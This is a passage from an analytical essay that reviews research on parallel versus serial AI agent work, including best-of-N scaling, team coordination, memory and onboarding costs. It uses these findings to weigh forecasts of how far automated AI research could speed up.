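Trammell gives two reasons to expect a limit on what parallel work can achieve in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, because many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but finishing a single chain of calculations sooner takes technical advances such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. A company can't avoid this by testing every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion versions to test.

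Adding more copies of the same AI may stop helping sooner than adding more people would, because the copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but AI teams are currently much less varied.

The ceiling rises as parallelization technology improves, and the long-run effect depends on how quickly it does. Trammell distinguishes three cases.

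| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after AI takes over research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but slower than research inputs grow | Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

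Suppose a company already has as many AI researchers as it can use. If its AI workforce doubles every three months and that ceiling doubles once a year, then after a year it will have sixteen times as many researchers but be able to use only twice as many. A forecast that applied λ to the full sixteenfold increase would overstate the gain, and the error would grow each year.

Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit on progress. If so, there is little historical evidence about the ceiling on gains from adding researchers, because the world rarely reached it. Trammell argues that forecasters need to estimate this ceiling and have barely begun, but doesn't claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion in AI progress.

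Whether fifty people can all do useful work in the same week depends on the size of the task. A large AI company can employ far more than fifty people at once, but if more than a few work on a single small training program, they may start testing the same changes.

### Separating lost labour from harder problems

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The experimenters could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

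Larger groups use up the easy improvements faster, so their later gains would be harder to achieve even if they coordinated perfectly. A curve that flattens as groups get larger therefore wouldn't prove that agents were wasting effort. Trammell stresses that the design has to separate these effects. One way would be to let a single agent work for longer as well. If sixteen agents achieve in one day what a single agent achieves in four, both have made the same progress and faced the same rise in difficulty. The sixteen are then equivalent to one agent working four times as fast, which gives λ = 0.5. Experimenters would also have to give each agent the same computing per day, or a shortage of chips would look like a failure to coordinate.

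The result might not carry over to a whole company. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so agents would spend little time waiting for results, whereas the researchers behind a leading model may wait weeks for a large run. The short runs would therefore make λ look too high. If today's agents all think alike, λ would look too low for a more varied team. The single agent might also run out of ideas and stall, as agents did in METR's tests, which would make adding agents look more useful than it is.

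In the full paper, Trammell also suggests studying the order of past improvements to NanoGPT. If each one works about as well without the others, many people could have found them at the same time, but if some work only once others are in place, people probably had to find them in sequence. Contestants in the speedrun kept building on the design that one of them had adapted from computer vision, which is at least one sign of such a sequence. Researchers could test this with fairly little computing by removing earlier improvements from the program one at a time and checking whether the later ones still help.

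## Do AI agents do better with one long run or many short ones?

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it all on one long run of an AI agent or divide it among many short runs. Several research groups have compared these options with the total held constant, which is close to the test that Trammell proposed. Some found that dividing the computing power greatly improves results, and others found that it makes them much worse.

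### Keeping the best of several attempts

The simplest way to use many short runs is best-of-N, running N independent attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average. The better of two runs scores 7.1, averaged over all ten pairs. The average rises to 8 with three runs, 8.6 with four and 9 with all five, so each extra attempt adds less than the one before.

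If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Attempts (N) | a(N) | Expected best if μ = 50 and σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1 |
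| 200 | 2.75 | 77.5 |

Suppose the scores of one-week efforts at a problem are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A year-long effort would have to average about 72.5 to match the expected best of fifty one-week efforts. If the standard deviation were only 2, an average of about 54.5 would be enough. Separate attempts are therefore most valuable when results depend heavily on luck or on which approach someone tries.

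Best-of-N counts only the best result, whereas the formulas in earlier sections added up what everyone produced. Counting only the best suits a search for the fastest version of one program, because the company needs only one of the fifty versions. But if fifty people each find a different small improvement to a training method, the company may be able to use all fifty, and counting only the best would then badly undervalue their work.

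### How long each attempt has to be

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured when splitting a budget across several runs starts to work better than spending it all on one. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and set budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Each model could spend its budget on one run or divide it equally among two, five or ten, and a task counted as solved if any run solved it.

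| Benchmark | Solved with one run | Solved with ten runs, same total | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead | Tokens per run at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 | 22,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million | 0.5–1 million |
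| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million | 0.9–1 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million | 2.3–3 million |

The percentages are for the largest budgets tested, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered questions without tools, so even a short attempt could succeed and a new one might take a different approach. On the other three benchmarks, they worked in an environment that kept their changes, such as a folder of code, and later steps built on earlier ones. On those three, a single long run solved more than ten shorter ones until the budget neared the top of the tested range, where the ten runs overtook it.

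This looks much like the effect of a fixed amount of start-up work, since an attempt that ends too early yields nothing. The minimum useful length also varies widely between tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, each attempt needed about a thousand times as many tokens as on HealthBench before it was worth running ten attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at what long runs had achieved by an earlier point instead of running separate short attempts. This comparison may be unfair to short runs, because an agent told it had a tenth of the budget might have planned differently, just as someone with a one-week deadline works differently from someone whose manager unexpectedly stops a project after a week.

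The comparison may also be unfair to long runs, because many of them stopped before they had used their full budget. The researchers ended a run when it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Among runs that received no feedback on whether their answers were right, this rule ended more than 90% on every benchmark except TerminalBench. Ten short runs therefore probably used more of the shared budget than one long run did, which may explain some of their advantage.

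### What the second half of a long run adds

Wang and colleagues tested how an agent's results change when it works for longer. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, to write a program that classifies the points in a network, scored from 0 to 100. Each run's score was that of its best submission so far, so it could never fall. The average was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve.

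| How to spend twelve agent-hours | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for twelve hours | 52.7 |
| Two agents that share notes, for six hours | 57.4 |
| Two independent agents for six hours, keeping the better result | 57.6 |

Running a second agent for six hours added between five and six points, while running the first agent for six more hours added less than one. The shared notes made no visible difference, so the team's gain came from the second attempt. Scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across these runs, so the bell-curve formula predicts a gain of 5.9 points from a second attempt, close to what Wang and colleagues measured.

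The evidence on session length comes from this one task, and there were only ten teams of two. The six-hour and twelve-hour scores come from the same 101 runs, measured at two different times. Agents that expected to stop after six hours might have paced themselves differently.

Wang and colleagues say that the flat second half fits Liu and colleagues' finding that an agent's return per token falls during a single session. Comparing a long run with fresh attempts is one way to detect such a slowdown. If running k times as long is worth k fresh attempts, the long run should beat one further attempt with probability k/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best. A run ten times as long should therefore win ten times out of eleven. In the two-week programming contest that showed people overtaking agents, the agents were improving more slowly than this by the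 end of their 24-hour runs, so by then they would have gained more from starting again than from carrying on.

*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports another possible sign of slowing. GPT-5.6-sol worked on 75 tasks for up to six hours each, and its average response shrank from about 337 tokens in the first two hours to 214 after that. This is weak evidence of lower productivity, because an agent may also write less when it has finished designing a solution and is making routine adjustments.

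Agents may get worse partly because they see their own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total while looking up one number after another. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record of earlier steps, the more mistakes the models made on later ones. Deleting old steps from the record helped. That would favour short sessions over one long one, as long as each session passes on the correct total. However, models trained to reason in writing before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, so this effect probably explains less of the slowdown in newer agents.

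### Workers that share their results

The agents in those comparisons either worked alone or gained nothing visible from sharing. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which sharing makes a large difference. Each worker is an agent with its own processor (GPU). It writes a program for a machine-learning contest, and the system scores the program and stores it in a shared database. For the next attempt, a worker usually tries to improve a high-scoring program from the database, or combines two. Even a single worker is therefore closer to a series of short runs than to one long run, because every step starts from stored work.

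The researchers tested it on 30 past contests and ranked its results against those of the human entrants. With 24 GPU-hours to spend, the average percentiles were:

| How to spend 24 GPU-hours | Average percentile |
|---|---|
| Eight workers that build on each other's programs, for 3 hours | 59.9 |
| One worker that builds on its own programs, for 24 hours | 56.8 |
| Eight workers that start from scratch every time, for 3 hours | 54.7 |

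The eight sharing workers began slightly behind the single worker, probably because they spent the first few GPU-hours on a varied set of starting programs. They led by 3.1 points at 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the 3.1-point lead could be chance, but the lead's continued growth is more convincing evidence of a real difference.

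Eight workers did more in three hours than one did in 24, which would imply a parallelization exponent above 1. Coordination alone can't explain this result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the single worker was more likely to get stuck improving a mediocre approach, while eight workers tried more directions and could abandon the poor ones.

Without sharing, that advantage nearly disappeared. After 72 hours, the eight workers that always started from scratch reached 65.2, while a single worker that built on its own results reached 63.5 with an eighth of the computing. The eight that shared reached 76.0. The workers that started from scratch couldn't use their own earlier programs either, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of building on other workers' programs from the benefit of a worker building on its own.

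Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fitted a formula for the percentile P that N workers reach in t hours:

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1),

using logarithms to base 10. It accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in average results for one, two, four and eight workers over 72 hours. Both logarithms flatten as they grow, so doubling the time and doubling the workers each help less and less. The best use of a fixed budget is therefore a compromise. For 144 GPU-hours, the formula gives:

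| Workers | Hours each | Predicted percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 66 |
| 9 | 16 | 72 |
| 144 | 1 | 61 |

The best number of workers and the best length of run both grow with the square root of the budget, so with four times as much computing, it is best to use twice as many workers for twice as long. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that this advantage of using more workers is specific to their system. They also chose a formula in which P approaches 100 as the number of workers grows without limit, so its good fit is not evidence that adding workers would keep helping at large numbers.

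Wang and colleagues found that a large group of agents sharing one set of notes can do worse than the same number split into separate teams. Each team had a forum where agents posted what they had tried and how it scored. On the network task, a team of ten averaged 79.0 after twelve hours, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. Good solutions spread quickly. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best program within ten minutes. But this copying can also draw a large team towards one idea. On all four tasks where they compared the two arrangements, ten teams of ten beat one team of a hundred, by 8 to 30 per cent.

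The bell-curve formula explains why a middle course can win.

| How to use 100 agents on the network task | Average of one attempt | Standard deviation | Predicted best | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

Running agents independently gives the most draws, but each draw is poor on average. If 100 agents work in teams of ten, they provide ten draws instead of 100. This lowers a(N), the expected distance of the best draw above the mean in standard deviations, from 2.51 to 1.54. With equal spread, a team therefore has to average about one standard deviation more than a single agent to match the best independent result. On this task, it averaged 2.3 standard deviations more. One team of 100 would need a much higher average still, because it provides a single draw and there are no others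 to choose from.

For nine of the study's twelve tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether ten teams or a hundred individuals would do better. Its predictions were least accurate on tasks where many runs failed completely or scores bunched below a ceiling.

The results for large teams are less certain than those for teams of ten. Wang and colleagues ran teams of a hundred only once or twice per task, and the forum's index showed these teams only the newest hundred posts and any they hadn't read, so some of the decline may be due to a crowded forum. On the network task, scores also didn't change smoothly with team size. Two teams of fifty both reached the maximum score, while twenty teams of five did worse than a hundred agents working alone.

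### Choosing without a reliable scorer

All these gains depend on an automatic scorer that can identify the best attempt. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens without one. They gave the model GLM-4.7-Flash eight attempts at questions that require long web searches, then compared ways to reach a single answer.

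| How the final answer is chosen | BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | Humanity's Last Exam (search questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 27% | 25% |
| Most common of eight answers | 33% | 26% |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 51% | 31% |
| Another agent inspects the attempts and writes an answer | 56% | 37% |
| A perfect scorer picks any correct answer | 59% | 51% |

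Eight attempts cost eight times as much as one, so the table doesn't compare equal budgets. It does show that most of the benefit of extra attempts can be lost if nobody can recognise a good answer. The agent that read the attempts recovered some of that benefit and added only about 6 per cent to the cost of the eight runs.

The problem is clearest on medical questions. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 28 percentage points on HealthBench when an outside grader picked the best attempt. Lee and colleagues had three models choose the answers they were most confident in on the benchmark's hard questions. Two models' average scores rose, from 8.7 to 9.9 and from 12.9 to 13.0, and the third's fell from 9.7 to 8.8. The two studies graded answers differently, but the gap between their results is still large enough to matter.

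A similar difference explains some of the harm from dividing work that Kim, Gu and colleagues reported in 2025. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four kinds of small team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and form of organisation, with the same maximum total number of steps for each side. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and the system joined their outputs together without checking them or choosing between them. These teams succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the success rate fell from 52 to 44 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues found a small gain from independent attempts on the similar SWE-Bench Pro, but they counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked.

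Long runs also need a reliable scorer. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let agents measure their own progress, with different test data each time, the average percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With a fixed test that the agents couldn't see, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. An agent that mistakes a lucky result for an improvement will base its next steps on that result, so more time doesn't help.

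AI research includes both kinds of problem. Anyone can time a training run, so a company can easily pick whichever of fifty short efforts made training fastest. But it may take weeks of computing to find out whether a promising idea still works in a much larger model. Testing fifty such ideas properly is impractical, so best-of-N is much less useful for them.

### Tasks with a fixed order

Kim and colleagues found their largest gains and losses on tasks that differ in how easily they can be divided. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinating agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for one agent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One agent could study regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third assess the effect on operations, without waiting for one another.

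PlanCraft, which tests planning in Minecraft, has tasks that are done step by step. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe took an instant to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, while the four kinds of team succeeded 17 to 35 per cent of the time, a relative drop of 39 to 70 per cent. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others.

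Wang and colleagues found that a manager made teams of agents worse on three tasks, though Kim's results with financial analysts might have suggested a benefit. The agents were improving one solution by trial and error, and nobody could know in advance which parts to hand out. Workers under a manager had to wait for instructions and couldn't see each other's results. A manager is probably more useful when a problem has obvious parts.

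Separate attempts can also achieve less when a task has many steps, even with a perfect scorer. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes t steps with probability 0.99^t.

| Steps in the task | One attempt succeeds | At least one of fifty attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 13% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.2% |

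Fifty attempts can get an agent through a moderately long task, but they barely help once the task is five times longer. Making each step more reliable works better. If each step succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, a single attempt would complete 1,000 steps 37 per cent of the time.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether parallel attempts could supply that reliability. At every step of their running-total task, they had Gemma3 12B, a small model, give several direct answers and took the most common one. They used enough answers to make the total text about as long as the model's reasoning when it wrote it out once. Voting helped slightly, but writing out the reasoning helped far more. Many quick guesses can share the same error, while a model that writes out its calculation can use the result of each part in the next.

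The test of voting was small, with one model on an artificial task, and a scorer that recognised correct totals would have done better than a vote. In the same study, larger models also did much better when they reasoned step by step than when they answered at once. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably complete four steps in one response without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason first, completed more than a hundred.

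### Stronger models gain less from extra attempts

Several of these studies suggest that better models benefit less from dividing the budget. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models tended to gain less from using ten short runs instead of one long one on all five benchmarks. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a model that already solves most tasks has few left to gain. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models solved more with one long run than with ten short ones, which a shortage of unsolved tasks can't explain. They seem to have made better use of uninterrupted work. The comparison used only twelve problems, so a few lucky results could have changed the outcome.

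Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten still beat independent agents at every budget on three tasks, but they tied on three others and fell slightly behind on a mathematical proof-completion task. With the weaker Qwen model, teams had scored nearly three times as high as independent agents on that task. An even stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored well but varied little from run to run, so keeping the best of several runs barely raised its score. This corresponds to a high μ and a small σ in the bell-curve formula.

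A small σ makes repeated attempts less valuable without making a longer attempt more valuable. For example, an excellent agent could do everything it is capable of in the first hour, and then neither more time nor more attempts would help.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is at best a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. The estimate also comes from teams of at most four agents, which shared a fixed number of steps and used some of them to talk to each other.

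The Meta system offers weaker support for the same trend. For the newer of two Gemini models, the fitted constants imply that the best use of 144 GPU-hours is to run four workers for 36 hours instead of nine for 16. But the formula fits that model less well. It predicts that eight workers would reach about the 62nd percentile after three hours, but they reached the 72nd.

### From hours to years

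If we extend the formula for the older Gemini model to fifty worker-weeks, one worker running continuously for fifty weeks would reach the 76th percentile, while fifty workers running for one week and sharing their results would reach the 86th.

This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula. The researchers fitted it to runs of up to three days, and fifty weeks is more than a hundred times as long. They also tested at most eight workers. The fifty workers in this calculation build on each other's programs throughout the week, which fifty separate one-week efforts can't do.

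The tasks are another reason for caution, because each had a fixed goal and many let agents see a score as they worked. On several tasks in Wang's study, agents could submit a new solution every two minutes. An agent that makes little progress after six hours may have run out of ideas for that one problem. A researcher with a year can move to a better question, build tools or learn a new field, and the benefits may take months to appear. The experiments gave agents little opportunity for this, so the results probably understate what a capable researcher could gain from a long period.

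They also left out most of the start-up time. Every agent began with a clear description of the task and a working environment, and could try something useful within minutes. If an agent needed two days to understand a large codebase, every six-hour attempt would fail, no matter how many a company ran.

Current agents are also a poor model of a person who remembers a year's work. When a run's record grew beyond about 130,000 tokens, McFadyen and colleagues replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote. The agent could then lose details that a person would have remembered, such as why an early experiment failed. Better memory could make long runs more valuable even if the task stayed the same, so a slowdown in today's agents may be weak evidence about AutomatedCorp's researchers.

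A more relevant experiment would give agents several weeks, let them choose their own questions and improve their own tools, and compare them with groups that have the same total computing but must start over every day. It would also have to count all the useful results each side produced, because a research company can benefit from more than its best one.

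## Which start-up, switching and waiting costs would automated researchers face?

Each person who joins a large software project may take months to reach full speed. An AI company has to put only one copy of a model through that period. As Trammell notes, other copies can then start with the same trained network and the same context, which is the text available to the model as it works. Suppose it takes 60 working days to learn AutomatedCorp's project. If all 200,000 researchers learned it separately, they would need 12 million working days in total. One copy working at fifty times human speed would finish in about 29 hours, and the company could start the rest from its context. Even if the company had to prepare one copy for each of a thousand different jobs, the total would be 60,000 working days, half a per cent of the time needed for separate learning.

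Such copies would lose almost no time to learning the project across fifty one-week efforts, so s in the fixed-cost formula is close to zero. A year of an AI researcher's work is then worth about fifty of its weeks, before we count diminishing returns or duplication.

Copying doesn't help a company combine the results. After a week, fifty copies have fifty different records of their work, and each copy has to read what the others did or continue without knowing it. Copying also spreads mistakes. A wrong line of code remained uncorrected throughout Ought's longest relay, and a wrong belief in AutomatedCorp's shared context would reach all 200,000 researchers as soon as they started work.

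AI is making onboarding faster for people too. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of new data scientists who give its coding agent, Claude Code, their entire codebase "to get productive quickly". If such help cut the time a newcomer needs to reach full speed from a month to a week, a year would be worth 99 one-week efforts instead of 384.

### A complete record and a limited view of it

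Programmers often need time to get back into their own code after a break, but an AI copy doesn't get tired or forget while it is paused. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs every event in a session. If the program running the agent crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event.

Preparing the agent's workspace also takes time. At first, every session on this service had to copy the code and start a separate computing environment before the model could produce anything. Anthropic's engineers then had agents create that environment only when they needed one, which cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60 per cent and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90 per cent. This one change shortened the wait for every later session, which is rarely possible with the time people take to settle in.

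But an agent can't use the whole log at once. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills. The network relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones.

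People take longer to read a longer record of earlier work, while an agent that always fills the same context window spends the same time reading but sees a smaller share of the record as it grows. If each week's work would fill the window ten times, by the end of a year the agent can see at most one five-hundredth of its record at once.

Developers have several ways to cope with this, all of which can lose detail. The model can summarise the older part of its record, which Anthropic calls compaction. Claude Code keeps such a summary along with the five files it used most recently. An agent can also write notes to itself, or use helper agents that may read tens of thousands of tokens and often return only 1,000 to 2,000. In each case, a model has to select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. The agent can recover omitted details from a full log, but only if it detects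 that something is missing.

Some of these costs have already shrunk with better models. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summaries alone didn't fix this, so the engineer's team cleared the whole context and started a fresh agent with a handover file, which added delay and used more tokens. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the problem, so the engineer went back to one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages. An estimate of handover costs based on one model may therefore be out of date when the next is released.

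### Do agents use what they have learned?

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an agent's start-up cost directly. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. The agents kept their session and files between tasks in one version and started each task afresh in the other.

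All five agents reached a first valid solution sooner when they kept their earlier work. The largest saving was 9.2 minutes, nearly a third of the time available. After a quarter of the time, agents with earlier experience scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than those without it. By the deadline, the gap had fallen to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 clearly ended with better results, while the other four finished within a point of their scores without the experience.

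That is the pattern a fixed start-up delay should produce. Nine minutes matter a lot in half an hour but hardly at all in a 40-hour week. If each effort lost nine minutes once, at the start, a year would be worth 50.2 one-week efforts. Experience also seems to have helped only with getting started. When Qin and colleagues started timing at the first valid solution and counted only improvements on it, the experienced agents did slightly worse than the fresh ones.

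Most of these comparisons used a single pair of runs. An agent could understand each task within minutes, but learning a company's whole codebase would take longer. A series of five short tasks also gives an agent little experience to draw on.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether written lessons could replace the continuous session. They gave fresh agents lesson cards that earlier agents had written about the same series of tasks, cards about unrelated tasks, or no cards. Relevant cards changed how the agents began and searched, but didn't reliably improve the final result. Some very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

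*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that an agent can do well only by learning as it goes. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The benchmark measures how much an agent improves over starting fresh each time, as a share of the possible improvement.

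| Model | How it kept its experience | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Automatically selected memories (Mem0) | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% |

The best result across six kinds of work was about a quarter of the possible maximum. A common failure was sticking to an early, wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it. Keeping the whole history usually worked at least as well as the more elaborate systems, but this becomes impossible once the history outgrows the context window, which would happen long before the end of a year.

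Companies that sell memory systems report better results. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the agents' memory. Harvey, a legal software company, said its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The announcement doesn't include the original completion rate, and a rise from 1 to 6 per cent would mean much less than one from 15 to 90. Still, dreaming can pass a lesson from one agent to all the others overnight, which is much harder to do with people.

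### Is lasting learning a hard problem?

Notes and summaries leave the trained network unchanged, whereas people get better at their jobs without rereading everything they have done. Many researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and they disagree about how hard it will be to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem would be easier to solve than it looked. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

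If Patel is right, an automated researcher starts each day like a very able newcomer with good notes, so a year of its work is really a series of short efforts linked by those notes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it implausible that such researchers would work out how to build general intelligence while lacking learning abilities that children have. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects AI researchers to become superhuman at AI research first, and then to invent an algorithm that learns from far less data. Patel and Forethought therefore disagree partly about whether AI must be able to learn well before it can do the necessary research.

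The tests by Qin and Asawa suggest that the problem remained unsolved for the models they used, which didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The thought experiment avoids the question by assuming that AutomatedCorp's researchers match the best humans, which they couldn't do over a year without learning during it. A forecaster who accepts that assumption shouldn't then count the memory problems of present-day agents against them.

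### What does fifty times human speed include?

Greenblatt's factor of fifty includes a factor of three for working around the clock. According to a footnote in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the remaining factor of about 17 includes quicker thinking, better coordination, and sharing work in progress with weaker models so that some tasks get done faster. Greenblatt doesn't divide it further. If coordination contributed a factor of 1.7, for example, the AI would think ten times as fast as a person.

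The fifty already includes a factor of three for working nights, so multiplying by three again to get 150 counts the nights twice. The 17 already partly reflects how much more easily AI workers hand over tasks, so adding a bonus for that also double counts. The saving from shared onboarding is less clearly part of the 17, and a forecaster could reasonably count it separately, but only once, because a company that has already trained its copies doesn't save that time again each week.

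Greenblatt's figure is essentially the one from AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, but that project doesn't always define speed in the same way. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts about a million copies thinking at fifty times human speed, or 500 words per second. This figure covers only thinking speed, so working around the clock would be a further advantage. The *Timelines Forecast* defines a coder with a speed of 30 as one that finishes tasks in a thirtieth of the time, however fast it thinks.

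### How long is a one-day training run?

If the factor of 17 comes entirely from faster thinking, an AI researcher can do as much thinking during a 24-hour training run as a human does in about 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour working days. In a passage quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic describes powerful AI as running at 10 to 100 times human speed, but warns that slow software or the physical world may hold it back.

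People avoid much of this waiting by running experiments overnight. Someone who starts a 16-hour run at the end of the day and reads the result the next morning loses no working time. For an AI researcher that works around the clock, all 16 hours fall within working time.

Suppose each step of a project takes eight hours of human-speed thinking, followed by a run. A person completes one step a day if the run finishes overnight. An AI researcher does the thinking in 29 minutes, then waits for the run to finish.

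| Length of run | Thinking time that passes for the AI | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 minutes | 47 times |
| 1 hour | 17 hours | 16 times |
| 16 hours | 33 working days | 1.5 times |

Automated researchers would get nearly the full benefit of fast thinking on research like the NanoGPT speedrun, where a run takes under two minutes, but almost none on research that needs an overnight run at every step.

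Shared tools can cause waiting too. When the number of code changes Anthropic merged each day grew more than tenfold, its system for storing and combining code became what the company calls its biggest development bottleneck. Anthropic took five months to move to a new system. For researchers who work fifty times as fast as people, a five-month wait would be equivalent to about 21 years, though they would presumably also build the replacement sooner.

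### What did AI researchers expect?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about full automation with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Like Davidson and Houlden's, the scenario replaces each employee with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast. The company has enough extra chips to run the copies, but its supply of chips for experiments grows only at the usual rate. The interviewers asked how much faster a large past project would have gone and how much faster the whole field would move.

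| Researcher | A past project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent faster | 1.5 to 3 times as fast |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times as fast | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times |

Most of them said the main constraint was the time that experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more thinking wouldn't bring an enormous speed-up.

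Amdahl's law gives a sense of what these estimates imply. If experiments take as long as before and everything else goes 30 times as fast, a project that finishes 1.5 times as fast must originally have spent about two-thirds of its time on experiments, and one that finishes ten times as fast about 7 per cent. The researchers probably didn't disagree that much about how long experiments take, since they also disagreed about how much of that time better planning could save. One thought that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5 per cent, while another said tenfold.

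The five researchers are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also disagreed about whether the advantage grows with time. Researcher 4 expected three years' progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' progress only about three times as fast. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to be larger over the longer period.

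### Think, switch or run something smaller

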